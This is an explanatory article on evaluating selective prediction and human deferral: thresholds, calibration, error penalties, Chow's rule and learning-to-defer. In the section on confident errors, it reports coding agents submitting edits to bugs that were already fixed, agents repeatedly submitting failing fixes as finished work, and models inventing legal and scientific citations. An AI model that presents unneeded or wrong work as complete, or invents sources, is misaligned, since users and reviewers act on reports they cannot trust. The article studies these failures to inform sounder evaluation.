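# Evaluating selective prediction and human deferral: how to weigh confident errors, correct answers and abstentions

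## What selective prediction and deferral are, and why confident errors matter

In selective prediction, a system may decline to answer some of the cases it receives. It attaches a confidence to each answer and gives the answer only when the confidence is high enough. Otherwise it withholds the answer or defers, meaning it hands the case to a person. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), motivates this approach by noting that machine learning now helps with diagnoses, credit offers and driving, where a wrong output can do serious harm. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) traces the confidence rule to a 1970 paper by C. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

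Deferral is useful because people can't check every prediction. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month and its radiologists have time to read 3,000. Software reads all of them, the radiologists read the 3,000 with the lowest confidence, and the hospital accepts the software's readings for the other 7,000. If the software's mistakes are among its low-confidence readings, the hospital gets close to the accuracy of full review with less than a third of the work.

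But any mistake among the 7,000 also stands, because the software gave it high confidence and no radiologist looked at it. Most of the difficulty in evaluating a system like this is finding those mistakes and deciding how heavily to count them.

### The terms, on ten cases

An *answer* is the system's prediction for one case, such as "pneumonia" for one X-ray. Its *confidence* is a number from 0 to 1, such as 0.95, that the designers intend as the probability that the answer is correct. However, answers given with 0.95 confidence may not be correct 95% of the time.

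Two imaginary models, A and B, give the same answers to ten cases, eight correct and two wrong. The table lists the cases from highest confidence to lowest.

| Rank | Answer | A's confidence | B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 2 | correct | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| 3 | correct | 0.85 | 0.997 |
| 4 | **wrong** | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 5 | correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | correct | 0.70 | 0.70 |
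| 7 | correct | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 8 | correct | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 9 | **wrong** | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | correct | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The system answers without review when its confidence is at least the *threshold*, written t. With t = 0.75, both models answer ranks 1 to 5 and hold back ranks 6 to 10.

What becomes of the five cases below the threshold depends on the arrangement around the model. *Abstention* means giving no answer, whatever happens to the case next: the software leaves the diagnosis field blank. *Deferral* means passing the case to a named alternative, here usually a human reviewer, whose answer then counts: the X-ray goes to the radiologist on duty and her reading enters the record. (Radiologists misread X-rays too, so deferring a case does not guarantee a correct answer.)

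Two fractions describe the result. Let N be the number of cases, n(t) the number with confidence at or above t, and w(t) the number of wrong answers among those. Then

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{n(t)}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = \frac{w(t)}{n(t)}.$$

*Coverage* is the share of all cases that the system answers itself, which in the example is five out of ten, or 50%. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the answered cases only, here one out of five, or 20%. Models A and B have the same coverage and selective risk. Raising the threshold can never increase coverage. People usually raise it to lower selective risk, but on a small sample selective risk can rise instead. In the example, moving t from 0.75 to 0.80 removes a correct answer and raises selective risk to 25%.

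The wrong answer at rank 4 is a *confident error*, meaning that its confidence is at or above the threshold, so somebody acts on it without review. Some papers call this a silent failure. The wrong answer at rank 9 has a confidence of 0.55 and goes to the reviewer, along with four correct answers. Whether an error counts as confident therefore depends on the threshold t as well as the model. An operator who picks 0.95 because it sounds safe would send A's rank-4 error to review but let B's through.

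*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often answers at that confidence are correct. If a model gives 100 answers at 0.90 confidence and about 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Both models get three of their top four answers right, but B's average confidence on those four is 0.996 and A's is 0.875, so B looks worse calibrated there, though ten cases are far too few to settle the matter. *Ranking quality* is how well confidence places correct answers above wrong ones, whatever the numerical values. Both models place the rank-4 error above five correct answers, so their ranking quality is imperfect and equal.

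A model can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to rank its correct answers above its wrong ones. If it assigns 0.80 confidence to all ten cases and gets eight right, it is perfectly calibrated on those cases, but no threshold separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser argues that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. Lowering B's top four confidences to match A's, for example, would improve B's calibration but leave the order unchanged, with the wrong answer still ranked fourth.

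One real example is GLiDE, a family of models that choose one of several listed options and assign a probability to each. Allahyar and colleagues report that one version, GLiDE V1.2, chose correctly 81.5% of the time on a sample from a public leaderboard. At t = 0.9, its coverage was 56% and its selective risk was 2.6%, so about 1.5% of all cases were confident errors, compared with 18.5% errors in total. Deferring at that threshold would send roughly twelve of every thirteen errors to a reviewer, who would have to read 44% of the cases.

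That is a good result, and GLiDE had the best calibration of the ten highest-ranked models on its leaderboard. Even so, 0.72% of its answers were both wrong and given a confidence of 0.95 or more, compared with 2.65% for a competing model, Jev 1.14. At a million decisions a day, that would be 7,200 such errors for GLiDE and 26,500 for Jev. Calibration also varied by subject. The average gap between GLiDE's confidence and its accuracy was 1.8 percentage points on language tasks and 7.5 on knowledge questions, so a threshold that works on one kind of question may let through too many errors on another.

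### A caller's threshold and a model's own "I don't know"

A system may leave a question unanswered because the model's confidence score fell below a set threshold, or because the model generated "I don't know". These two kinds of abstention look alike in a log file but work quite differently.

The caller, meaning the person or program that uses the model, sets the threshold t. The model produces an answer and a confidence, and the caller applies the threshold to decide whether to use the answer. Allahyar and colleagues describe deferral as "imposed by the caller after inference". The caller can change t without retraining the model, and two callers can run the same model at different thresholds.

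GLiDE learns to output "I don't know" as an extra answer option. If a question has options A, B and C, "I don't know" becomes the fourth, and the model spreads its probability over all four. It outputs "I don't know" when that option gets the largest share. How often this happens depends on training. For knowledge questions, Allahyar and colleagues trained their model towards "I don't know" where the starting model lacked confidence in its own answer. An application can use both mechanisms, accepting any "I don't know" and deferring any other answer that falls below t.

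If a model answers too readily, a caller can use a confidence threshold to hold back its weaker answers, provided the model gives better answers higher confidence. But a caller who sees only the final output can't recover the good answers lost when a model says "I don't know" too often.

Training does not reliably teach a model when to hold back. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four coding agents (language models that can run commands and edit files) reports of software bugs that Mehta had already fixed. The right response was to submit nothing. Each model edited the correct code on 60% to 90% of its runs, and only GPT-5 regularly abstained cleanly, on 40% of its runs. Asking an agent to fix a bug does encourage it to change something, and newer models have since replaced the ones Mehta used. But users of those agents could not have taken a submitted patch as a sign that the code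 needed one.

### Why a confident error costs more

People who use these systems where safety is at stake usually count a confident error as worse than an abstention, often many times worse. Somebody has to choose that ratio, and the reasons for setting it high have more to do with what happens around the error than with the error itself. A missed pneumonia does the patient the same harm whether the software printed 0.99 or 0.80. Likewise, at t = 0.75, the rank-4 errors of A and B do the same harm if nobody reads the confidence score.

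The error at rank 4 does more harm than the error at rank 9, mostly because no one checks it before the answer is used. A reviewer has to spend time on the error at rank 9, but may catch it.

People often do read a model's confidence, either as a number or in words, and this creates a further problem. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports experiments with 301 participants on how a model's wording changes belief in its answers. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They never saw the model's internal confidence. For 179 of the participants, the researchers had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and also varied the length of the explanation.

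For all three models in the study, each step up in expressed certainty raised participants' confidence in the answer, with very strong statistical evidence each time. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given the models' ordinary explanations, participants rated a random correct answer above a random wrong one only about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, so it contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

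Participants' beliefs about the model's answers carried over into their own choices, at least weakly. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and 82% of their responses matched the model's answer. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a fix by keeping only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates became more accurate, but their own answers did not, probably because they lacked the knowledge to do better once warned.

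The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all long out of date, and most participants had no expertise in the subjects. A radiologist should be better at resisting a confident claim about an X-ray than a layperson is at resisting one about colliding carts. The effect seems likely to run in the same direction for most readers, but its size among experts is unknown.

The best-documented harm from confident errors comes from court cases. In 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). An invented citation has party names, a volume and a page, just like a real one, and no confidence score to warn the reader.

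Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court and tribunal decisions about such material. It includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented content, with a few exceptions for unconfirmed allegations. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), the database contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Hicks notes that most of them involve people representing themselves.

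The count is not an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI help, and it omits every invented citation that no court noticed. It also seems to be growing more slowly. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth with more than five weeks still to run. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the slowdown, and does not regard hallucinations as a major problem, "all things considered". The cases document a system with 100% coverage whose users skipped the review, but nobody recorded a confidence for the citations, so they are confident errors only in a loose sense.

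Some cases in Charlotin's database also show unreviewed errors spreading into later work that relies on them. In a Québec arbitration from April 2026, the arbitrator relied on authorities that did not exist, and a court annulled the award. In a Georgia case from May 2026, the database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as users of AI. The state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back.

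Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Other researchers and AI systems now build on those papers.

A chain of programs can act on an uncertain answer within seconds. For example, one program extracts a date from a contract, a second computes a deadline from it, and a third sends the notice. Unless an engineer has set up the first program to pass on its confidence along with the date, the second receives only the date and computes the deadline as if the date were certain.

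Copying makes matters worse again. Ten radiologists who each misread 5% of X-rays will mostly misread different ones, so a second opinion helps. Ten copies of one model tend to misread the same ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with groups of ten agents answering 50 questions. Between agents running the same model, errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 would mean independent mistakes and 1 identical ones. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that N correlated ones are worth is

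$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

where ρ is the correlation. Ten agents at 0.68 come to about 1.4. The ten together were right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error, so the nine extra opinions bought nothing measurable.

Mehta found the same repetition in coding agents. Four models each tried to fix each of 50 real bugs five times, and a fix counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every run and solved the bug on 44% of them. All five of its fixes failed on 19 of the 50 bugs, and those bugs account for 68% of its failed runs. The failed fixes for a given bug also resembled one another far more than fixes for unrelated bugs did, as if each run had started from the same misreading. Mehta recorded no probabilities, so "confident" here means only that the agent submitted its work.

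This is evidence against a popular, easy check, which is to run a model several times and trust the answer if the runs agree. On those 19 bugs, a monitor that looked for completed, consistent work would have flagged nothing. Using a different company's model helps with some of them, but all four models failed on every run for eight of the 50 bugs.

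## Setting the price of an error, an abstention and a correct answer

An evaluator has to decide how much worse a confident error is than an abstention. The usual method is to give each correct answer 1 point and each abstention 0, and to subtract L points for each wrong answer, where L is the *error penalty*. At L = 9, one wrong answer cancels nine correct ones. L also determines how confident a system should be before it answers.

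### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. Giving it earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, while abstaining earns nothing. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining when

$$p - L(1-p) \ge 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \ge \frac{L}{1+L} = t.$$

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Highest error probability worth accepting |
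|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1% |

Setting L = 0 gives ordinary accuracy, under which guessing never lowers the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, scored four language models at L = 0, 1, 3 and 9. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used penalties of up to 100 points per wrong answer, which puts the threshold just above 0.99.

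A small penalty for errors doesn't make abstaining better than answering when a question has few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer has a probability of at least 0.5, so abstaining can't improve the expected score unless the penalty L exceeds 1. With four options, L must exceed one third. Similarly, Jiang (2026) proves in *Answer or Abstain* that, for systems that learn yes-or-no labels from examples, allowing abstention does not improve the best guaranteed score at thresholds up to 0.5.

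Some evaluators reward abstention instead of punishing errors. They give 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so the system should again answer when p is at least t. To convert these scores to the penalty scale, Kalai and colleagues subtract t from each and divide by 1 − t, which gives 1, 0 and −L. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instead gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. At t = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

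These scales create the same incentives but can leave very different impressions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, scored 12 training checkpoints of small open models at t = 0.75. On the penalty scale they scored between −1.08 and −0.23, plainly worse than the 0 they would have got by never answering. On the reward scale the same results range from 0.48 to 0.69, and a reader who doesn't know that never answering scores 0.75 could take 0.69 for a decent score.

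The scale also matters when averaging results over several thresholds. At t = 0.99, a perfect system beats one that always abstains by a full point on the penalty scale and by 0.01 on the reward scale. Errors at high thresholds can dominate an average on the penalty scale but have little effect on an average on the reward scale.

### Chow's rule

The rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read printed characters on business documents such as cheques, and who published the theory in 1957 and 1970. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. In the 1957 paper, Chow gave each kind of mistake its own weight, because reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. A clerk would presumably notice an asterisk in the middle of an amount. Chow also gave weights to correct readings and rejections,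 and considered undetected errors the most serious problem in designing such a machine.

The 1970 paper has a simpler version, with one cost for any error (W<sub>e</sub>), one for any rejection (W<sub>r</sub>) and one for any correct reading (W<sub>c</sub>). The machine should reject a character when the probability of its best reading is below 1 − c, where

$$c = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}.$$

This c is the *rejection cost* on a scale where a correct answer costs 0 and an error costs 1. The scores of 1, 0 and −L correspond to costs of −1, 0 and L, which rescale to 0, 1/(1 + L) and 1, so c = 1/(1 + L) = 1 − t. Chow calls the rejection cost t, so a threshold of 0.9 in the notation used here appears as 0.1 in the 1970 paper.

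The average cost per case combines selective risk and coverage:

$$\text{expected cost} = \text{selective risk} \times \text{coverage} + c \times (1 - \text{coverage}).$$

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, trace the cost to Chow's 1957 paper and credit this way of splitting it to later work by Ran El-Yaniv. The formula and the point score always rank systems the same way at a given L, because the average score equals 1 − (1 + L) × expected cost.

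Chow also pointed out that some of the rejected readings would have been correct. At the best threshold, each further rejection removes about c errors. With L = 9 and c = 0.1, the next hundred cases that a system might withhold contain about ten errors and ninety correct answers. Withholding them saves ten penalties of 9 points and gives up ninety correct answers worth 1 point each, so the system gains nothing. If it withholds more than that, it loses more points in correct answers than it saves in errors.

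Examiners use the same arithmetic in negative marking. If each question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, a blind guess earns nothing on average (L = 0.25, t = 0.2). Examiners choose the penalty to make blind guessing worthless, not to reflect the harm from a wrong answer, so exam penalties are a poor guide to setting L in a hospital.

### The ten cases at five penalties

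Models A and B give the same ten answers, eight of them correct, but differ in their confidence on the top four. The table shows each model's score per case when it answers only if its confidence is at or above the threshold that matches L.

| L | t | A answers | A's score | B answers | B's score | Score for answering all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
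| 3 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0 | 4 | −9.6 | −19.0 |

The models tie up to L = 3 because they answer the same cases. At L = 9 the threshold is 0.90, so A abstains on the rank-4 error, where its confidence is 0.80, but B answers with confidence 0.99. A answers two cases and gets both right. B answers four, gets three right, and loses 9 points on the other. Chow's formula gives the same result. A's expected cost is 0 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and B's is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.16. Multiplying each cost by 10 and subtracting it from 1 gives the points per case, 0.2 for A and −0.6 for B.

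B pays here for its overconfidence: only 75% of the answers it gave were correct, and breaking even at L = 9 takes 90%.

Underconfidence also lowers the score. At L = 3, both models would have scored higher by answering every case. The five cases they abstained on had an average confidence of 0.60, but four of the five answers were correct, and giving them all would have raised the score from 0.1 to 0.2. With only five cases, this could easily be luck, but a similar gap between confidence and accuracy over thousands of cases would mean that the system was abstaining too often.

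With better confidence scores, abstaining can help a lot. At L = 9, the coverage and error rates that GLiDE V1.2's developers reported imply that it would lose about 0.85 points per question if it answered everything, and gain about 0.41 if it answered only when its confidence was 0.9 or more.

### Where the prices come from

OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues note that it doesn't quantify the differences. No single set of numbers would suit every question because, as they point out, inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit.

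One way to set L is to ask the people who will use the answers how often the system could be wrong before they would rather have no answer. For example, a radiologist could say whether she would prefer the software's readings or blank fields if it were right on 19 of every 20 X-rays, and then if it were right on 9 of every 10. If she has no preference at an error rate of e, then t = 1 − e and L = (1 − e)/e. An error rate of 5% gives L = 19.

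The question has to be about cases that are all equally doubtful. People who say they can accept 5% errors often mean 5% across everything the system answers, which is a much looser demand because cases just above a threshold are wrong more often than the average answered case. GLiDE's selective risk at a threshold of 0.9 was 2.6%, even though the threshold admits answers with up to a 10% chance of being wrong. An evaluator who converted that 2.6% directly into a penalty would get L = 37, about four times too high.

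Where the outcomes have money values, L follows from them directly. If V<sub>c</sub>, V<sub>a</sub> and V<sub>w</sub> are the values of a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, then

$$L = \frac{V_a - V_w}{V_c - V_a}.$$

Suppose a correct automatic reading saves $8, a blank is worth nothing and a wrong reading costs $400. Then L = 50 and the threshold is 0.98. If abstaining means paying a reviewer, V<sub>a</sub> has to include that cost.

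The harms from errors and abstentions are often measured in different units. A missed tumour harms the patient, a deferred X-ray takes staff time, and a hospital may refuse to say how many deferrals are as bad as one missed tumour. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, examine two ways to avoid making that comparison. The operator can fix the highest acceptable selective risk and answer as many cases as possible within it, or fix the coverage and minimise the selective risk. They prove that both, like Chow's costs, lead to a strategy of answering when the expected loss on a case is below some cut-off. The hospital's cut-off still implies a number of deferrals per missed tumour, and it is worth working out that number to see whether anybody would defend it.

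#### Different prices for different errors

A single L treats a missed disease and a false alarm alike. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives formulas for separate prices. In the simplest case, a correct answer costs nothing and every deferral costs the same, and each possible answer gets its own threshold:

$$t_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of deferring}}{\text{cost of that answer being wrong}}.$$

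Suppose the penalty is 1 for deferring an X-ray, 5 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed pneumonia. The software should then report pneumonia when the probability of pneumonia is at least 0.80, report a clear chest when that probability is at most 0.01, and defer the X-ray otherwise.

Hu's full version has six costs, one for each of the three decisions when the patient is sick and one for each when the patient is healthy. The six costs reduce to two thresholds, so many sets of costs lead to the same decisions. Doctors who can't agree on the costs may find it easier to agree on the thresholds.

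#### Trying a range of penalties

When nobody can settle on L, an evaluator can check whether the choice matters. If a system gives the same answers whatever the penalty, its score per question is its share of correct answers minus L times its share of wrong ones. Two such systems swap places at

$$L^{*} = \frac{\text{difference in correct share}}{\text{difference in wrong share}}.$$

Kalai and colleagues ran two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without mentioning any penalty. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Although o4-mini has the higher accuracy, L\* is 0.046/0.560, or about 0.08, so GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about a twelfth of the credit for a correct answer. A buyer choosing between them doesn't need to decide whether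 L should be 3 or 9, because GPT-5-mini scores higher at both values.

With the same figures, GPT-5-mini scores below zero once L exceeds 0.77, and a program that declines every question then beats both models.

### The case against heavy penalties

A system that abstains on every question scores zero, which surprisingly often beats a model that answers. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models that Kalai and colleagues tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded) scored below zero on SimpleQA, even though the prompt stated how abstentions and errors would count. Moon's 12 checkpoints also scored below zero at L = 3.

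A negative score could result from low accuracy or from too few abstentions. Moon's checkpoints got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer, so low accuracy explains some of the loss, but the score alone can't show how much. It helps to report coverage and the share of correct answers next to the score, along with the score of 0 that a system would get by always abstaining. Without those figures, a rise from −1 to 0 could look like an improvement even if the model had only stopped answering.

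Scoring an abstention as 0 also assumes that a person who gets no answer is no worse off than before. That is reasonable for a trivia question, but much less so for someone who asks at night whether two medicines are safe together, gets "I don't know", and has nobody else to ask. Delay does harm too. If a blank field in the $400 example holds up treatment at a cost of $12, L falls from 50 to 19.4 and the threshold from 0.98 to 0.95, because abstaining is now worse and the error is only as bad as before.

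Sometimes the harm from delay falls mostly on the people who most need an answer. In the pneumonia example, suppose deferring does 5 units of harm if the patient is sick and still 1 if the patient is healthy. By Hu's formulas, the software should now report pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 0.44, down from 0.80. Reports made at probabilities between 0.44 and 0.50 are more likely wrong than right, but they still do less harm on average than deferring, because a false alarm is no more harmful than keeping a sick patient waiting.

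Every method of abstaining also loses correct answers. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. On Gemini 3 Pro this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, and correct answers from 71% to 61%. Losing ten correct answers to prevent nineteen errors is worthwhile only if L is above about 0.5. Medical advice easily meets that condition, but a tool that suggests titles for a slide deck may not, because the user can see at a glance that a suggestion is bad.

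How much a system can reduce its loss by abstaining depends on where its doubtful cases lie. Jiang analyses the worst case for labels without noise. Suppose the right answer is "yes" above some unknown cut-off, such as a certain blood pressure. A learner then needs to abstain only in the narrow gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" in its training data, and abstaining removes most of the extra loss from a high penalty. Now suppose the right answer is "yes" only between two unknown limits. A small pocket of "yes" cases could lie almost anywhere, and even with plenty of data, abstaining reduces the loss by no more than a constant factor, however large L becomes. In this second case, a heavier penalty mostly lowers the system's score, without giving it a way to avoid errors at little loss.

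Another limitation of a fixed penalty, whatever its size, is that every wrong answer loses the same number of points. At L = 9, a wrong answer loses 9 points whether its confidence was 0.91 or 0.999, because confidence affects the score only through the comparison with the threshold. That is fair if the threshold never changes and nobody reads the confidence value. If the threshold may change, Estienne and colleagues warn that a system that does well at one rejection cost may do badly at another, and they propose averaging over many costs. A single setting can easily mislead, since an evaluator who tested A and B only at L = 3 would have called them equal.

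## Costing deferral to a human reviewer

Deferring a case has a cost even if abstentions are scored at 0, because someone has to pay a reviewer and the reviewer is sometimes wrong. To price a deferral, an evaluator needs the cost of a wrong answer that someone acts on (C<sub>e</sub>), the cost of one review (C<sub>r</sub>), and the share of deferred cases that reviewers get wrong (e).

### The deferral rule

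Suppose the model's answer has probability p of being correct. Accepting it costs (1 − p)C<sub>e</sub> on average. Deferring costs C<sub>r</sub> for the review plus an average of eC<sub>e</sub> for the reviewer's mistakes. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_e > C_r + e\,C_e, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < 1 - e - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves this rule for single fields that software reads from financial documents. If the rule's right-hand side is zero or less, review is never worth its cost, however doubtful the answer is.

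With C<sub>e</sub> = 100, C<sub>r</sub> = 5 and e = 0.03, the threshold is 0.92. With e = 0.10, it falls to 0.85 because less accurate reviewers are worth consulting on fewer cases. The sum e + C<sub>r</sub>/C<sub>e</sub> replaces the rejection cost in Chow's rule, so a threshold of 0.92 corresponds to an error penalty L of 11.5.

Some published rules leave out the reviewer's mistakes. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the threshold 1 − C<sub>r</sub>/C<sub>e</sub>, which is 0.95 at these prices. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also assumes perfect reviewers to keep the analysis simple, and leaves imperfect ones to future work. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, accepting an answer with p = 0.93 costs 7 on average and reviewing it costs 15, but the 0.95 threshold still sends it to review.

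The rule also depends on an accurate p. *Act or Escalate?* proves that a constant bias in the model's confidence moves the threshold by the same amount, and that the cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If a model overstates its confidence by 0.05, an operator who sets the threshold at 0.92 accepts answers with as little as an 87% chance of being right.

When some errors cost more than others, equally confident answers may need different treatment. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a version of the rule for false alarms and misses. Suppose a review costs 1, a false alarm 5 and a missed pneumonia 100, as in the earlier X-ray example, and the reviewer is wrong on 5% of X-rays both with and without pneumonia. If the software reports a clear chest with 0.95 confidence, accepting costs 5 on average and reviewing costs about 1.5, so the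 X-ray should go to the reviewer. If it reports pneumonia with 0.95 confidence, the answer should be accepted, since accepting costs 0.25 on average and reviewing costs about 5.8 because the reviewer may overrule a true pneumonia.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a model would get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong if it answered them all. The system instead defers the 200 cases with the lowest confidence, which include 30 of those 50 errors. Reviewers get 10 of the 200 deferred cases wrong (5%). As before, each error costs 100 and each review costs 5.

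| Arrangement | Reviews | Final errors | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Defer 200 cases | 200 | 30 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Fully human | 1,000 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 30 final errors under deferral, 10 are reviewers' mistakes and 20 are confident errors that no reviewer saw. The fully human row assumes a 5% reviewer error rate on every kind of case. Reviewers would probably do better on the 800 easier cases, but even if they got all 800 right, full review would cost 6,000.

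Sending more cases to review would not help. The 800 accepted answers have an error rate of 2.5%, half that of the reviewers, so reviewing them all would replace 20 errors with 40 and add 4,000 in fees. At these prices, the cheapest threshold leaves the confident errors in place. This would change if someone could build a second signal that narrowed those errors down to 100 suspicious cases, since reviewing them would cost about 1,000 in fees and reviewer mistakes and remove 2,000 in model errors.

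Whether deferral lowers the hospital's costs also depends heavily on the reviewers' error rate, e. The model's 30 errors among the deferred cases would have cost 3,000, and the reviews cost 1,000, so reviewers can make up to 20 mistakes (10%) before deferral costs more than accepting all the model's answers. If only accuracy mattered, they could make up to 30 (15%), as many as the model made on those cases.

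### Learning to defer

Using a single value of e assumes that a reviewer is equally accurate on every kind of case. But a radiologist may be excellent at spotting fractures and average at spotting early pneumonia. If so, the software should send her more of the fracture cases it is unsure about. Learning to defer is a family of training methods that account for the reviewer's strengths in each case.

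Madras and colleagues posed the problem in 2018, and the standard method comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. The best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. If consulting the expert has a price, it comes off the expert's side of the comparison:

$$\max_y P(Y=y \mid x) \;\le\; P(M=Y \mid x) - c(x).$$

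Here x is the case, Y is the correct answer, M is the expert's answer, and c(x) is the cost of consulting the expert, as a fraction of the cost of an error. This is the earlier deferral rule, except that e can now vary from case to case.

To train a model to follow the rule, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" as one more possible output, written ⊥, and use the loss

$$-\log s_y(x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log s_\perp(x),$$

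where s is the share of probability that the model gives each output and m is the expert's recorded answer. The first term rewards probability on the correct answer y. The second rewards probability on deferral, but only where the expert was right. If the best answer to a case has a 0.80 chance of being correct and the expert has a 0.90 chance, the loss is lowest when the model gives 0.80/1.90 = 0.42 to the answer and 0.90/1.90 = 0.47 to deferral. Deferral is the larger, so the system defers, as it should. Researchers call a loss *consistent* if driving it to its minimum always produces the best decisions.

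Training the model together with the deferral decision can work better than training the model alone, estimating the expert's accuracy separately, and comparing the two. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case with two groups of patients, where the expert diagnoses the larger group perfectly and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. Training the model alone fits the line to both groups, and it does badly on each. Joint training can assign the larger group to the expert and fit the line well to the smaller one.

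Consistency is a limited guarantee because it assumes a model flexible enough to represent any rule. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) studies losses designed to also work when the choice of models is limited. In its formulation, the cost of a deferral can be a multiple of the expert's error plus a constant, which matches C<sub>e</sub> and C<sub>r</sub>.

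*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess cost of decisions when training stops early. If the training loss is u above its minimum and no decision costs more than C<sub>0</sub>, the average cost per decision is at most 2√(C<sub>0</sub>u) above the best achievable. With C<sub>0</sub> = 1, a gap of just 0.01 in the training loss allows an excess cost of 0.2 per case, so an evaluator should measure the cost of the decisions directly.

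Their system also chooses what extra information to buy for the expert, and they show that a natural-looking loss, which multiplies this decision with the choice of expert, can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one expert costs 0.10 per case without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. Minimizing this loss selects the second expert instead, because the first expert's 0.90 option counts against it even though nobody would use that option. Their method had the lowest average loss at every fee they tried on two datasets, though they measured this on development data.

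All these methods need the expert's past answers on many cases, so a system fitted to last year's radiologists may send the wrong cases to the radiologists working this year.

### CoDoC and what followed

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) applied the idea to medical images. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) described the system, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in July 2023.

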